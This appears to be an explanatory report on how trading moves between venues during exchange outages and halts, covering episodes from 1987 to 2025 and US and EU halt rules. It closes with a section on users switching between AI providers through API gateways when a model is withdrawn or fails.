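To trade elsewhere during a breakdown, brokers must already have connections to another venue. A broker may need membership of that venue, access to its prices, tested router settings and a way to complete the payment and delivery of shares. Optiver notes that many European firms can complete trades only through the systems linked to their main market. Brokers also need to get back the orders they have already sent to the failed exchange. The EU's market regulator has recommended allowing exchanges to offer to cancel all waiting orders after a serious fault, according to The TRADE's *ESMA publishes recommendations for trading venues*. Such a cancellation would have freed the orders trapped at ASX.

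Someone must also have the authority to decide when the market switches to the backup. Otherwise, brokers and market makers may each wait for the others to move. Most Australian brokers wanted the exchange to stay closed for the day if it had not reopened within two hours of a breakdown, or by 2 p.m. at the latest. Once they knew the main market would not reopen that day, they would have a reason to trade elsewhere. In 2016, Chi-X suggested that it, ASX and ASIC open a shared line of communication during any breakdown. ASX did not adopt the idea, so in 2020 Chi-X had to rely on the same public updates as everyone else.

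European exchanges have since published plans for breakdowns but have not always followed them. In AFME's statement *Exchange outages highlight need for stronger action on market outage protocols*, associations of banks, fund managers and trading firms complain of confusion in recent incidents and cite a disruptive breakdown in July 2025. They want exchanges to publish an update at least every 15 minutes and to mark their data clearly as "closed", so that trading systems can switch automatically, according to AFME's *Equity Market Outages*.

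## Halts that leave futures or foreign markets open

A halt can stop trading in a share on every venue in a country while related investments stay open, such as an index future, a fund that holds the share, or a similar contract abroad. Some investors may complete their trade in those markets, for example by selling an almost identical futures contract in another country. Others may keep their shares and hedge them by taking a position that gains if the shares fall. Many will not trade, but will use the price in the open market to judge what their shares are worth.

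Hedges make the leakage rate harder to interpret. Suppose a fund wants to sell $55 million of shares during a halt, and instead sells 1,000 E-mini contracts worth $55,000 each. When the shares reopen, it sells them and buys the futures back. The sale of the shares was only delayed, but futures trading rises by $55 million during the halt, which looks like complete migration.

### Five seconds without futures on 6 May 2010

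The fall in share prices during the flash crash never triggered a market-wide halt in shares. The only whole market to halt was E-mini futures, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. while shares kept trading. The E-mini then traded without interruption while the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) repeatedly slowed trading in individual shares.

According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, the future fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. The last six points of that fall took five milliseconds and came from stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts. The spread had been 0.25 points for most of the hour but briefly widened to 6.5 points, or $325 a contract. At that moment an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading.

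Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. CME Group testified that the future reopened with a bid of 1,056.50 and an offer of 1,056.75, so the spread was back to its usual size. The price then rose by more than 40 points.

The balance of waiting orders also changed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, compared the number of contracts offered for sale with the number bid for, across the ten best prices on each side. Offers heavily outnumbered bids before the pause. Afterwards, the ratio returned to its pre-crash level, and bids later outnumbered offers.

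The closest substitute for the E-mini was SPY, a very heavily traded exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. Five hundred SPY shares are worth about as much as one futures contract, so CME Group could compare trading in the two:

| Time (p.m.) | E-mini contracts | SPY, in equivalent contracts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 19,935 | 3.7 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 41,181 | 3.9 |
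| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 58,653 | 4.2 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 47,431 | 5.8 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 205,188 | 26,791 | 7.7 |
| 2:55 to 3:00 | 112,800 | 29,505 | 3.8 |

At the average pace between 2:45 and 2:50, about 4,700 futures contracts, worth roughly $250 million, would have traded during the five-second pause. To absorb all of that trading, SPY would have had to trade at nearly seven times its own average pace for those five seconds. SPY's volume fell by 19% from the previous five minutes, while futures volume rose by 11%. A brief burst of extra SPY trading might not show up in these totals, but over the ten minutes after the pause began, trading became more concentrated in futures.

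The figures also give little support to the idea that the NYSE's slowdowns moved trading to Chicago. Futures volume peaked while many NYSE shares were slow, but the number of trades on the NYSE was rising at the same time.

### Prices after the pause

Before the pause, orders for SPY on Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey began to change seven or eight milliseconds after the futures price changed in Chicago. Aldrich and colleagues found no such response in the eight minutes after the pause, and the usual pattern did not return until about 2:55.

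SPY also traded above the future for about three minutes from shortly after 2:46:30, with the gap reaching five index points or more. Five points were worth $250 a contract, which would normally have led arbitrageurs to buy the future and sell SPY.

The breakdown in arbitrage began before the pause. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* dates its start to 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, according to Aldrich and colleagues. A likely reason is that arbitrageurs had been buying futures and selling SPY as prices fell. Each trade looked profitable, but the firms could not reverse their positions while the market kept moving one way, and they may have reached limits on how much they could hold. New firms would have needed several minutes to step in.

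Menkveld and Yueshen argue that when arbitrage fails, a large seller on one venue has to rely on the buyers already there, which can be extremely costly. They offer what they call suggestive evidence that this failure contributed to the crash. If they are right, a market can lose access to buyers in a linked market even when both are open.

CME Group (2010) concluded that the pause gave traders time to supply liquidity, which led shares to recover. CME had an interest in that conclusion, although the timing supports it. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because another change came at nearly the same moment. Reports of some SPY trades had been reaching the public data feed with growing delays. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, so traders could tell that the prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and accept that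 the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

Some shares did not recover when futures did. More than two minutes after the future reopened, Accenture traded at one cent. A market maker can infer from a rising index future that the whole market is recovering, but can learn little from it about the right price for one company, and the rise does not oblige anyone to buy.

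### Shares that had not opened in October 1987

On the morning of 19 October 1987, index futures traded in Chicago while many NYSE shares had yet to open. The Brady report on the crash (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) found that the NYSE's specialists, the dealers responsible for particular shares, faced so many sell orders that many of them did not open their shares in the first hour.

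Much of the selling came from portfolio insurers, which managed money for pension funds and other institutions and used formulas to decide how much to sell as prices fell. In the first half hour they sold index futures equivalent to just under $400 million of shares, or 28% of the public's trading in the futures market. About $2 billion of shares changed hands on the NYSE in the same half hour despite the delays. The insurers usually sold futures anyway, so these sales were not necessarily displaced share trades.

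Some managers of US mutual funds sold US shares in London before New York opened, to get ahead of the selling they expected at home. One fund group sold just under $90 million there. That was small compared with New York's volume, but in London the managers could sell their shares instead of only hedging them.

The delayed openings also made the published share indices misleading. The indices used the latest price of each share, which for unopened shares was Friday's closing price. Suppose an index is the average of two shares that both closed at $100 on Friday. On Monday, one opens at $90, and the other is worth $90 but has not opened. The published index is 95, while a correctly priced future trades at about 90. The future looks about five points too cheap, but there is no gain from buying it.

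Bassett, France and Pliska (1989), in *The MMI Cash-Futures Spread on October 19, 1987*, tested how much of the future's apparent discount to the Major Market Index came from shares that had not yet opened. The index contained the shares of 20 large companies, and the last of them opened at 11:23 a.m. New York time. The researchers estimated the value of each unopened share from the price changes of the shares already trading, and also calculated the index using the smallest and largest of those changes. The future traded between the resulting limits for most of the opening period, so the large discount was not real.

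Arbitrageurs lost money by acting on the gap between futures prices and the published index. They placed orders to sell shares, expecting prices near those in the index, and planned to buy futures more cheaply. Specialists eventually opened the shares at much lower prices, in line with the futures. From about 10:50, the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures to cover their positions. Futures rose above the index by 11:00, and shares then rallied for an hour, according to the task force. The price signal from the open market therefore caused trades in both markets, even though it was partly wrong.

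### Selling moved from futures to shares

After the shares opened on 19 October, the clearest shift in trading was from Chicago to New York. Around 10:30 a.m., an institution that had been selling only futures began to sell shares too. By about 2 p.m. it had sold just under $1.1 billion of shares in 13 batches. Over the whole day, programs that sold baskets of shares without buying futures totalled $2.3 billion. The task force attributed most of this to portfolio insurers who switched because futures had become so cheap.

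Arbitrageurs moved more of the selling to New York by buying $1.7 billion of futures and selling the same value of shares. In total, about $21 billion of shares traded on the NYSE, and futures equivalent to almost $20 billion traded in Chicago.

In the afternoon, the link between futures and stocks weakened because the NYSE's computer system for delivering orders could not keep up. Arbitrageurs who could not rely on selling shares promptly stopped buying futures. In the hour from about 1:30 p.m., the future fell 12% while the index fell 7%. The future's discount to the index later reached 20 points, or $10,000 on a contract then worth $500 times the index.

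Researchers disagree about how much of this later gap was real. Bassett and colleagues argue that most of it reflected small delays in a fast market. If both markets are falling by one point a minute and share prices are five minutes behind, the published gap is five points, even though values in the two markets are the same. Kleidon (1992), in *Arbitrage, Nontrading, and Stale Prices*, found that unopened shares explain only the early gap. He attributes the later gap to the NYSE executing old buy orders at prices set before the market fell further. On this account, sellers did receive the high share prices, but those prices did not reflect what new buyers would pay.

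Kleidon and Whaley (1992), in *One Market?*, concluded that prices diverged across the markets mainly because of outdated order processing. This finding challenges the task force's use of the crash to argue for coordinated halts, since better computers would address the cause more directly. Halting one market alone would still be risky, however, because a halt blocks arbitrage just as slow order processing does.

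### The futures halt the next day

On 20 October, by contrast, futures stopped while many shares kept trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended its index futures at 12:15 p.m. because trading had stopped in some shares and there were rumours that the whole NYSE would close. The futures had fallen 27% since 10:00 and at one point traded 40 points below the index. Their lowest price implied a Dow of about 1,400, but the Dow itself was still above 1,700 at 12:30.

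The Dow then rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures reopened just after 1:00, still 17 points below the index, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in the next half hour.

The task force gave three reasons for the rally. Most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, investors who wanted to buy could no longer choose cheap futures over shares, and trading screens no longer showed the alarming futures price, which the task force compared to a billboard warning of further falls.

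If this explanation is right, the halt led many sellers to wait instead of moving to the open market. Some portfolio insurers had switched to shares that morning, but many had clients who allowed them to sell only futures. A substitute that one investor can use may therefore be off limits to another.

Shares rose during the halt and fell after it, but this is only one episode. The Dow had already risen nearly 200 points in the first hour that day and then lost the whole gain while both markets were open. Large companies were also announcing share buybacks, which helped prices recover in the afternoon. The futures halt probably raised share prices for a while, but its effect could have been much smaller than 125 points.

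### Tokyo without shares, October 2020

On 1 October 2020, a fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system suspended its normal share trading for the whole day, according to the official investigation for its owner, Japan Exchange Group. The exchange's *TSE Trading halt due to system glitch (Third report)* (2020) announced that its separate system for trades outside the main order book had also stopped, and that all prices it had sent out that day were invalid. The Osaka Exchange, where futures on Japan's Nikkei share index trade, operated normally.

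When the Tokyo Stock Exchange's system failed in 2020, smaller exchanges in Nagoya, Fukuoka and Sapporo also had to stop trading because they used the same system (Reuters, *Tokyo Stock Exchange paralysed by hardware glitch in worst-ever outage*, 2020). A problem with Nasdaq's shared data feed had similarly interrupted trading on other exchanges in 2013.

Investors lost access to a market where turnover had averaged 2.33 trillion yen (about $22 billion) a day over the previous year, according to Reuters. Nikkei futures ended the day 0.56% higher. There was no current share index, so the futures became the best public estimate of its level, and it is impossible to calculate a price gap between the two like the ones in 1987.

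An investor worried about the whole Japanese market could sell futures in Osaka and deal with the shares later, but the futures were no substitute for selling one company's shares to buy another's. Arbitrageurs could not trade the shares against the futures, so futures volume could have fallen even if many investors were hedging with them. The small price change suggests that there was no rush to sell, but it does not show how many investors used the futures market.

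Two differences from October 1987 would have kept futures calm in Tokyo. The halt was caused by a technical fault rather than a wave of selling, and everyone knew that the shares were closed. A clear halt can be less confusing than a partial one like that of 1987, when the published index kept combining new prices with old ones and made futures look mispriced.

### Chicago without futures, November 2025

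The reverse happened in late November 2025, when CME Group's futures and options stopped trading while many markets that depend on them stayed open. The cause was a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, where temperatures rose above 38°C. Fortune (2025) reported that CME Group announced the halt at 9:41 p.m. New York time on 27 November, Thanksgiving Day.

CME's futures and options were due to reopen at 7:30 a.m. Chicago time, according to Finance Magnates' *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’*. That made the halt nearly 11 hours long, and TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure* put it at more than 11 hours for some services. The halt covered contracts on US shares, government bonds, oil and gold, but BrokerTec, CME Group's platform for trading bonds directly, stayed open.

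Trading conditions worsened in some of the open markets. Finance Magnates reported that the spread on gold briefly widened more than twentyfold, enough to turn a spread of 30 cents an ounce into more than $6. Liquidity in US government bonds fell as traders moved to less transparent venues. Some trading therefore seems to have migrated, but this did not make the open markets more liquid.

Currency dealers who trade for immediate delivery often use Chicago futures to help set their quotes. During the CME futures outage, at least one of them stopped quoting, according to Risk.net's *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. The lack of interest rate futures data also affected dealers in some forward currency contracts, which fix an exchange rate for a later date.

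Small investors often trade through brokers who offer their own products based on futures prices. *What the CME Outage Teaches Us About Modern Markets* (Liimatainen, 2025) describes how, during the outage, these brokers withdrew products or relied on internal price estimates, and much of the trading stopped. Something similar happened on smaller European venues when a main share market halted. The currency and gold markets were far larger than those venues and had their own customers, but many of their dealers still took prices from elsewhere.

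The effect might have been different on a normal working day. The breakdown happened at night in the United States after a public holiday, so fewer dealers were available to replace those who withdrew. The main session on US exchanges was not due to start until an hour after futures trading resumed, so the breakdown did not show whether American investors would sell shares in large numbers when they could not sell futures.

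Traders may also have waited because they expected a short halt. A person with direct knowledge told Fortune that CME Group's information at first pointed to a brief outage. The expected length of a halt could matter more than its actual length, because traders who think a market will be back within minutes have little reason to set up a hedge elsewhere. By the time they learn that the halt will last all night, they have already lost hours.

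### The same future in Osaka and Singapore

Traders can move more easily when an exchange in another country offers nearly the same contract. In the 1990s, Nikkei futures traded in both Osaka and Singapore. Osaka had a rule that limited price movements during the day and could interrupt trading. *Intraday trading halts in the Nikkei futures market* (Martens and Steenbeek, 2001) uses transactions from both exchanges to test the rule's effects on prices, liquidity and volatility.

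They found that it generally did not reduce volatility or prevent price jumps, at least partly because Osaka's traders could trade in Singapore. Osaka also had daily price limits, which Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) studied in *The influence of daily price limits on trading in Nikkei futures*.

Osaka's rule may have failed because a short interruption did not change what traders thought the index was worth, so its failure does not prove that most trading moved. Changes in margin, the deposit that an exchange requires from futures traders, give better evidence that traders were willing to switch. *Race to the Center* (1996), an International Monetary Fund paper, found that when either exchange raised its margin, its volume fell and trading shifted to the other. Prices and volatility showed no consistent change.

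Higher margins last much longer than a halt, so traders have time to open accounts and change their routines. The size of the margin effect may therefore not apply to a halt of a few minutes. But repeated restrictions can build the connections that make later switching easy. Many Japanese institutions set up their own means of trading in Singapore during this period. The British bank Barings used to trade Tokyo shares against Osaka futures. After Osaka tightened its restrictions, Barings traders in Japan asked colleagues in Singapore to handle the futures side.

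When Osaka halted its futures, the underlying shares kept trading in Tokyo, so dealers in Singapore could still calculate what the index was worth. They could also buy an underpriced future in Singapore and sell the shares in Tokyo to offset the risk. The alternative venues lacked this advantage during German volatility halts.

### China's circuit breaker, January 2016

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that covered shares and index futures on the mainland but did not apply in Hong Kong or Singapore. If an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A move of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

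Futures on an index of 50 large mainland companies continued to trade in Singapore, and shares in many companies with mainland listings continued to trade in Hong Kong. Neither was a full substitute for trading on the mainland. Investors could not use a company's Hong Kong shares to settle a sale of its mainland shares, and the two often traded at very different prices. Controls on moving money abroad and restrictions on accounts also kept most mainland investors out of both markets.

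A foreign fund could hedge by selling the Singapore future while its mainland shares were frozen, then buying it back after selling the shares. Most mainland investors could use the foreign markets only as a price signal. Heavy selling in Singapore or Hong Kong on those days would not by itself show that trading had moved there, because the fear that closed the mainland market also gave investors abroad a reason to sell.

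Trading on the mainland fits the theory that people sell early when they expect a halt. After the 15-minute halt on 7 January, the index fell from the 5% limit to the 7% limit in only about two minutes. Bad news could also have caused a fall that fast, so it is unclear from this episode how much the rule contributed. If investors did rush to sell, the open market abroad was little help to those who could not trade there.

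### Greece's five-week closure, 2015

A closure lasting weeks gives investors more time to find a substitute, but the government may also stop them from moving their money. On 29 June 2015, Greece closed its banks and limited withdrawals and foreign transfers. The Athens exchange closed the same day and reopened on 3 August. A US exchange-traded fund that held Greek shares kept trading in New York.

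The fund lost about a fifth of its value on the first day, and the main Athens index fell by about 16% when the exchange there reopened five weeks later. The fund's drop was therefore an early sign of a large fall in Athens. The two figures are similar partly by luck, because Greece and its creditors reached an outline agreement on a new rescue loan in the meantime, and the fund and the index did not hold exactly the same companies.

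While the Athens exchange was closed, nobody could sell Greek shares there, so traders could not carry out the usual arbitrage between a fund and its holdings. The fund's price depended on what investors in New York would pay, and selling in New York could not spread to the Greek market until August.

An American who already owned the fund could exit by selling it. A London manager who owned Greek shares directly could hedge by betting against the fund, but still owned the shares. Greek savers could see the fund's price, but the limits on foreign transfers made it hard for them to act on it.

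## Rules that make a halt apply on every venue

After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges and regulators introduced rules that stop trading in a share on every US venue at once. Traders can still act before such a halt begins, or trade a substitute while it lasts.

### From a five-minute pause to price bands

The first new rule took effect within weeks. Under the rule, which the SEC (2010) announced on 10 June, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. According to Jenner & Block's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010), the exchange that listed the share had to declare the pause, and all other venues then had to stop trading it.

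At first the rule covered only companies in the S&P 500 index. In September the SEC (2010) extended it to the Russell 1000, a wider index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) explains that the rule covered all exchange-listed shares from August 2011, although the prices of less heavily traded ones had to move by 30% or 50% to trigger a halt.

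The new rule would have stopped Procter & Gamble's fall from $60 on 6 May at about $54 by pausing trading on every venue. The pause gave less protection against a sudden price jump, because only a trade at a bad price would trigger it. A single sale at a stub quote of one cent could trigger the pause, but the seller would still have sold for one cent unless the exchanges cancelled the trade.

Limit up-limit down began to replace the pause in April 2013. Under this rule, the public data feeds send every venue an upper and a lower price limit for each stock, and venues must prevent trades outside those limits. For most large companies, the limits are normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes.

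Suppose that average is $40, so the band runs from $38 to $42. A market order to sell cannot execute below $38 on any venue. If the lowest offer in the country drops to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause.

According to Cui and Gozluklu, halts became much rarer under the bands, except on 24 August 2015, when there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Pausing many shares separately can cause problems, because a fund's market makers need current prices for the shares it holds.

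### Halts for the whole market

Another set of rules stops all US share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

These halts date from 1988 and originally followed the Dow Jones Industrial Average. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (Connault, 2020), a study for the exchange IEX, describes how the triggers changed. The first halt came in 1997, after a 7.2% fall, and the consensus was that it had been needless. Regulators and exchanges then raised the lowest trigger to 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell 9.2%, too little to trigger a halt, and the consensus was that a halt would have been better. The lowest trigger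 later came down to 7%, and the S&P 500 replaced the Dow, partly because it was a better basis for halting shares and futures together.

The signal to halt passes through several organisations:

1. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index every second and sends it to the operators of the public data feeds.
2. The operators tell the exchanges when the index has crossed a trigger.
3. Each listing exchange halts its own shares and sends the operators a message for each one.
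4. The operators pass these messages on, and the other venues halt.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, also halts trading by dealers and dark pools and rejects reports of any trade made during the halt, according to CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*, a guide from one of the public data feeds. The NYSE's two options exchanges also halt, and they nullify any later trades.

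The listing exchange normally decides when each share reopens, and other venues wait for it. But if a share is still closed 15 minutes after the halt was due to end, FINRA may let dealers trade it once another exchange has started to. A fault at the listing exchange therefore need not stop all trading in the share.

| | Single-share pause, 2010 | Limit up-limit down | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
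| Trigger | 10% move in five minutes, for large companies | Best price stuck at a limit for 15 seconds | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% |
| Who starts it | Listing exchange | Listing exchange | Data feeds signal the trigger, then listing exchanges halt |
| Length | Five minutes | At least five minutes | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |
| Who restarts trading | Listing exchange | Listing exchange | Listing exchange |
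| Stops index futures? | No | No | Yes |

### The law behind a joint halt

An exchange that stays open while its rivals are halted could win business from them, so a voluntary agreement to halt might not last. Such an agreement among competitors could also raise antitrust questions. Federal law deals with both problems by giving the SEC power over how exchanges act together.

In section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 1975, Congress directed the SEC to help create a national market system. The section lets the SEC authorise or require exchanges and FINRA to act jointly in running that system, which they do partly through joint plans. Once the SEC approves a plan, the exchanges that belong to it must obey it and enforce it on their members. Under Rule 608, the SEC can propose changes to a plan, as can two or more of those exchanges acting together.

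Limit up-limit down is one of these plans. For the 2010 pause and the market-wide halts, each exchange and FINRA adopted matching rules with the SEC's approval. The law requires exchanges to follow their own approved rules, so none can reopen early to attract orders.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own rules, which the CFTC oversees, stop trading in index futures during a market-wide halt. Halting shares and futures together therefore depends on two regulators and two sets of rules.

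European Union law leaves more to each venue. Exchanges must be able to halt trading after a large price move, but they set their own triggers and report them to their national regulator. When a share's main market halts, that market must notify regulators, who can decide whether other venues should stop too. Other venues therefore stay open unless someone halts them too, so migration during short halts is limited mostly by traders' decisions to wait.

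### The end of liquidity replenishment points

As the price bands were phased in, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had to end its liquidity replenishment points, which slowed trading only on the NYSE. A notice published by the SEC set the end date as 8 April 2013 for the first group of shares to get the bands, and 1 August at the latest for the rest.

The SEC told the NYSE to end LRPs because it believed that several curbs operating at once could confuse investors. The NYSE complied "reluctantly" and criticised the SEC for not analysing the likely impact first, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Letter on Proposal to Amend Rule 1000 (with Barrentine Comment)*. The NYSE also argued that LRPs protected investors from price swings and gave them more confidence in the market, WatersTechnology reported.

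The complaint about the missing analysis was reasonable. Investigators of the 2010 crash had tested whether LRPs caused the shortage of buyers, not whether they helped on ordinary days. But the NYSE also had a commercial reason to object, since a rule shared by every exchange could not set it apart from its rivals. In 2010 it had admitted that LRPs worked fully only if other venues observed them, which is also an argument for a shared rule.

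The NYSE soon tried to bring LRPs back. It filed a revised plan in June 2013, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2013). SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, said the plan would reinstate LRPs until the second phase of the bands. In the first phase, the bands did not cover the start or end of the trading day, when several shares had fallen sharply.

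### The edges of a halt in March 2020

The 7% market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Connault mainly examined the first halt, on 9 March, and concluded that the system had worked well. Venues stopped at slightly different times. NYSE Arca executed a trade of 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, which lists eBay, had halted them.

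A much longer gap came before the halt. The index fund SPY was already down 7% at about 9:10 a.m., but a 7% halt cannot start before 9:30, and this one did not begin until 9:34:13. The official index was out of date because many NYSE shares had not yet opened, as in October 1987. Connault estimated that an index based on current values would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01. By that estimate, people could sell on any venue for about four minutes after trading should have stopped.

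The 7% and 13% halts can begin only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and the gap in coverage outside those hours may grow. The SEC has approved plans by NYSE Arca to trade 22 hours a day and by a new exchange, 24X, to trade 23.

During the halt, traders could still send orders to a share's listing exchange for the reopening auction. Other exchanges let them cancel orders but accepted no new ones, according to a second IEX article. According to the NYSE's 2024 guide, however, NYSE exchanges still accept market orders and some auction orders for shares listed elsewhere, but forward them to the listing exchange.

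The reopening was less orderly, because each venue had to receive word that the listing exchange had restarted. VDE, a fund that holds energy shares, last traded at $45.84 before the halt. Arca, its listing exchange, extended the reopening auction three times before reopening the fund at $54.00. Two old sell orders for VDE were still on Nasdaq, at $46.46 and $48.35. Their owners cancelled them after Arca reopened but before Nasdaq did.

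If the cheaper order had executed, a buyer could have resold the shares on Arca for a profit of up to $7.54 each. Most exchanges cancel such out-of-date orders when they reopen, so the risk was smaller than it looks. But traders with the fastest data could react to one venue's restart before another venue reopened.

VDE traded for only 16 seconds before limit up-limit down paused it again. IEX suggested that price gaps between venues may have contributed, but did not test this. The VDE example involves only a few traders, and neither article examines how well the halts in shares and futures worked together.

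### Trading that a joint halt does not stop

When a single share is paused, similar shares stay open. Cui and Gozluklu studied 54 trading pauses in the shares of large US companies between June 2010 and March 2013 to see how trading in related shares changed. They excluded pauses on days with scheduled company announcements.

The researchers chose related shares that arbitrageurs were likely to trade. For each paused share, they found the five others whose returns were most strongly correlated with it over the previous six months, after removing the effects of the market, company size and share price relative to the company's assets. They also looked at pairs trading, in which traders bet that a gap between the prices of two shares that usually move together will close.

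During the pauses, trading volume and short-term volatility rose in both kinds of related share. Cui and Gozluklu attribute this to arbitrageurs. For example, a pairs trader who has bought one share and bet against another cannot sell the first while it is paused, but can reduce the risk by closing the bet against the second, which adds to trading in that share.

Shared news could produce a similar pattern. Trading in Visa and Mastercard paused on the same day because of a Federal Reserve proposal on debit card fees. If only Visa had paused, heavy trading in Mastercard would have looked like spillover, even though the proposal affected both companies. Cui and Gozluklu compared the related shares with others to reduce this problem, but they had picked shares that tend to move together, so some of the effect may still come from shared news.

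The result shows that a joint halt can disturb markets that stay open. It does not give a leakage rate, because the extra trades in related shares may be new bets or hedges rather than trades moved from the paused share.

Traders can also change their behaviour before a joint halt. According to Cui and Gozluklu, Brogaard and Roshak (2015) found that informed traders became less aggressive under the 2010 pause rule, perhaps to avoid triggering it. Two older studies instead found signs that traders rush to trade before a halt. Either reaction could be stronger, even when every venue closes at once.

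### The proposal to rescind Rule 611

Rule 611, which protects each exchange's best automated quotes, affects halts and slowdowns that apply to only one exchange. The SEC proposed on 11 June 2026 to rescind this rule and another that restricts quotes in which one exchange's bid equals or exceeds another's offer.

The SEC gives three main reasons:

- **Cost.** Brokers in practice need a route to every exchange with protected quotes, however small. A Bank of America representative estimated that connecting to a new exchange cost the firm about $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year.
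- **Fragmentation.** The rule gives new exchanges an almost guaranteed income from connections and data, which encourages more of them to open. It can also force large investors to split orders among many small quotes, revealing their plans to faster traders.
- **Better technology.** Routing software now connects the venues quickly, and brokers would still have a legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers.

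The SEC looked at trading the rule does not cover, such as trading before and after normal hours, to show that prices would hold up. Trades at worse prices than the best quote made up 2.4% or less of the total in the second quarter of 2025. But in a separate analysis of small quotes in high-priced shares, their share of off-exchange trades was 11% to 19%. Both figures come from a market in which brokers already have routes to every exchange, so they may understate how common such trades would be if some of those routes disappeared.

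Critics doubt that repeal would save much money or be safe. A representative of Citadel Securities, a large dealer, told the SEC that small share and options venues cost the industry about $375 million a year. He did not expect repeal to lower that cost much, because firms were already connected to these venues and their duty to customers would make it hard to disconnect. Citadel Securities later urged the SEC to keep the rule, saying that repeal could hurt small investors and public exchanges, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026).

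Comments were due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), and the proposal set no date for a final vote. In October an SEC official said the rule would probably end in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gayed's investment newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026). The SEC could also choose a narrower change, such as protecting quotes only on exchanges above a minimum share of trading. Finance Magnates reported that a 1% minimum would leave seven exchanges protected and a 2% minimum would leave six.

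### What repeal would mean for an exchange that slows alone

The proposal would delete all of Rule 611, including the self-help exception, and the definitions that separate automated quotes from slow ones. Venues would no longer need the exception or the definitions to justify ignoring another exchange's price. Brokers would still have a duty to their customers, and in 2005 the SEC said that brokers could not ignore a better quote if experience showed they could probably trade against it.

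The likely effects on a struggling exchange can only be inferred. Brokers could leave as soon as they had doubts, without waiting for the exchange to flag its quotes or for another venue to declare self-help. The exchange might also get less warning, because it could lose the notice that a venue must now give it when declaring self-help.

Repeal could also make it harder to replace a large exchange that fails. The SEC expects that brokers may concentrate orders on the busiest venues and that some exchanges may close. If so, a breakdown at one of the remaining exchanges would remove more of the market's liquidity, and perhaps the price that others rely on. US traders might then be more likely to stop and wait, as European traders did in 2020.

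The joint halts would remain, since they do not depend on Rule 611. The limit up-limit down plan refers to the rule when it exempts certain trades, and the SEC notes that the exchanges may choose to amend such references.

The price bands would limit the damage if orders bypassed a slow exchange. Suppose a share has averaged $39.20 over five minutes and the NYSE has a bid at $39.10. With a 5% band, a market order that bypasses the NYSE cannot sell below $37.24 on any other venue. In 2010 it could have sold for one cent. The seller could still lose up to $1.86 a share by missing the NYSE's bid. Rule 611 already allows orders to bypass the NYSE's bid if the NYSE has flagged it as slow, so the larger legal change would be that the best bids on exchanges working normally would also lose the rule's protection.

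## Where users go when one AI service is withdrawn or fails

People who lose an AI service can move to another provider, wait for the service to return, or do without it. Moving can be quick, because software can automatically resend a failed request to a second provider. The best evidence on what users do comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. Most of the affected programmers whose choices are visible in public records went back to an older Anthropic model. Use of some rivals' models rose during those weeks, but a new Chinese model came out at the same time and may explain much of the increase.

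### How software switches to a second provider

Companies often connect their software to an AI model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A developer who wants a backup can put a gateway between the software and several AI providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 providers, according to *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between them.

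A gateway typically handles a failure in four steps:

1. The software sends the gateway a request with the user's question, the developer's instructions and a description of any tools the model may use, such as a web search.
2. The gateway forwards the request to the preferred provider.
3. If that provider returns an error or takes too long, the gateway picks the next one on its list and converts the request into the format that provider expects.
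4. The second provider answers, and the gateway converts the answer back.

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a program that converts instructions and tool descriptions from one AI service's format to another's. The conversion is necessary because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lay them out differently.

The backup can be the same model hosted by another company, much like the same share listed on another exchange. But the two hosts may run the model differently. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which AI models sat a graduate economics exam, reports that one host of the model DeepSeek R1 cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000, so an answer that was complete on the second could break off halfway on the first. A second host also does not help if the model's owner has to withdraw it everywhere.

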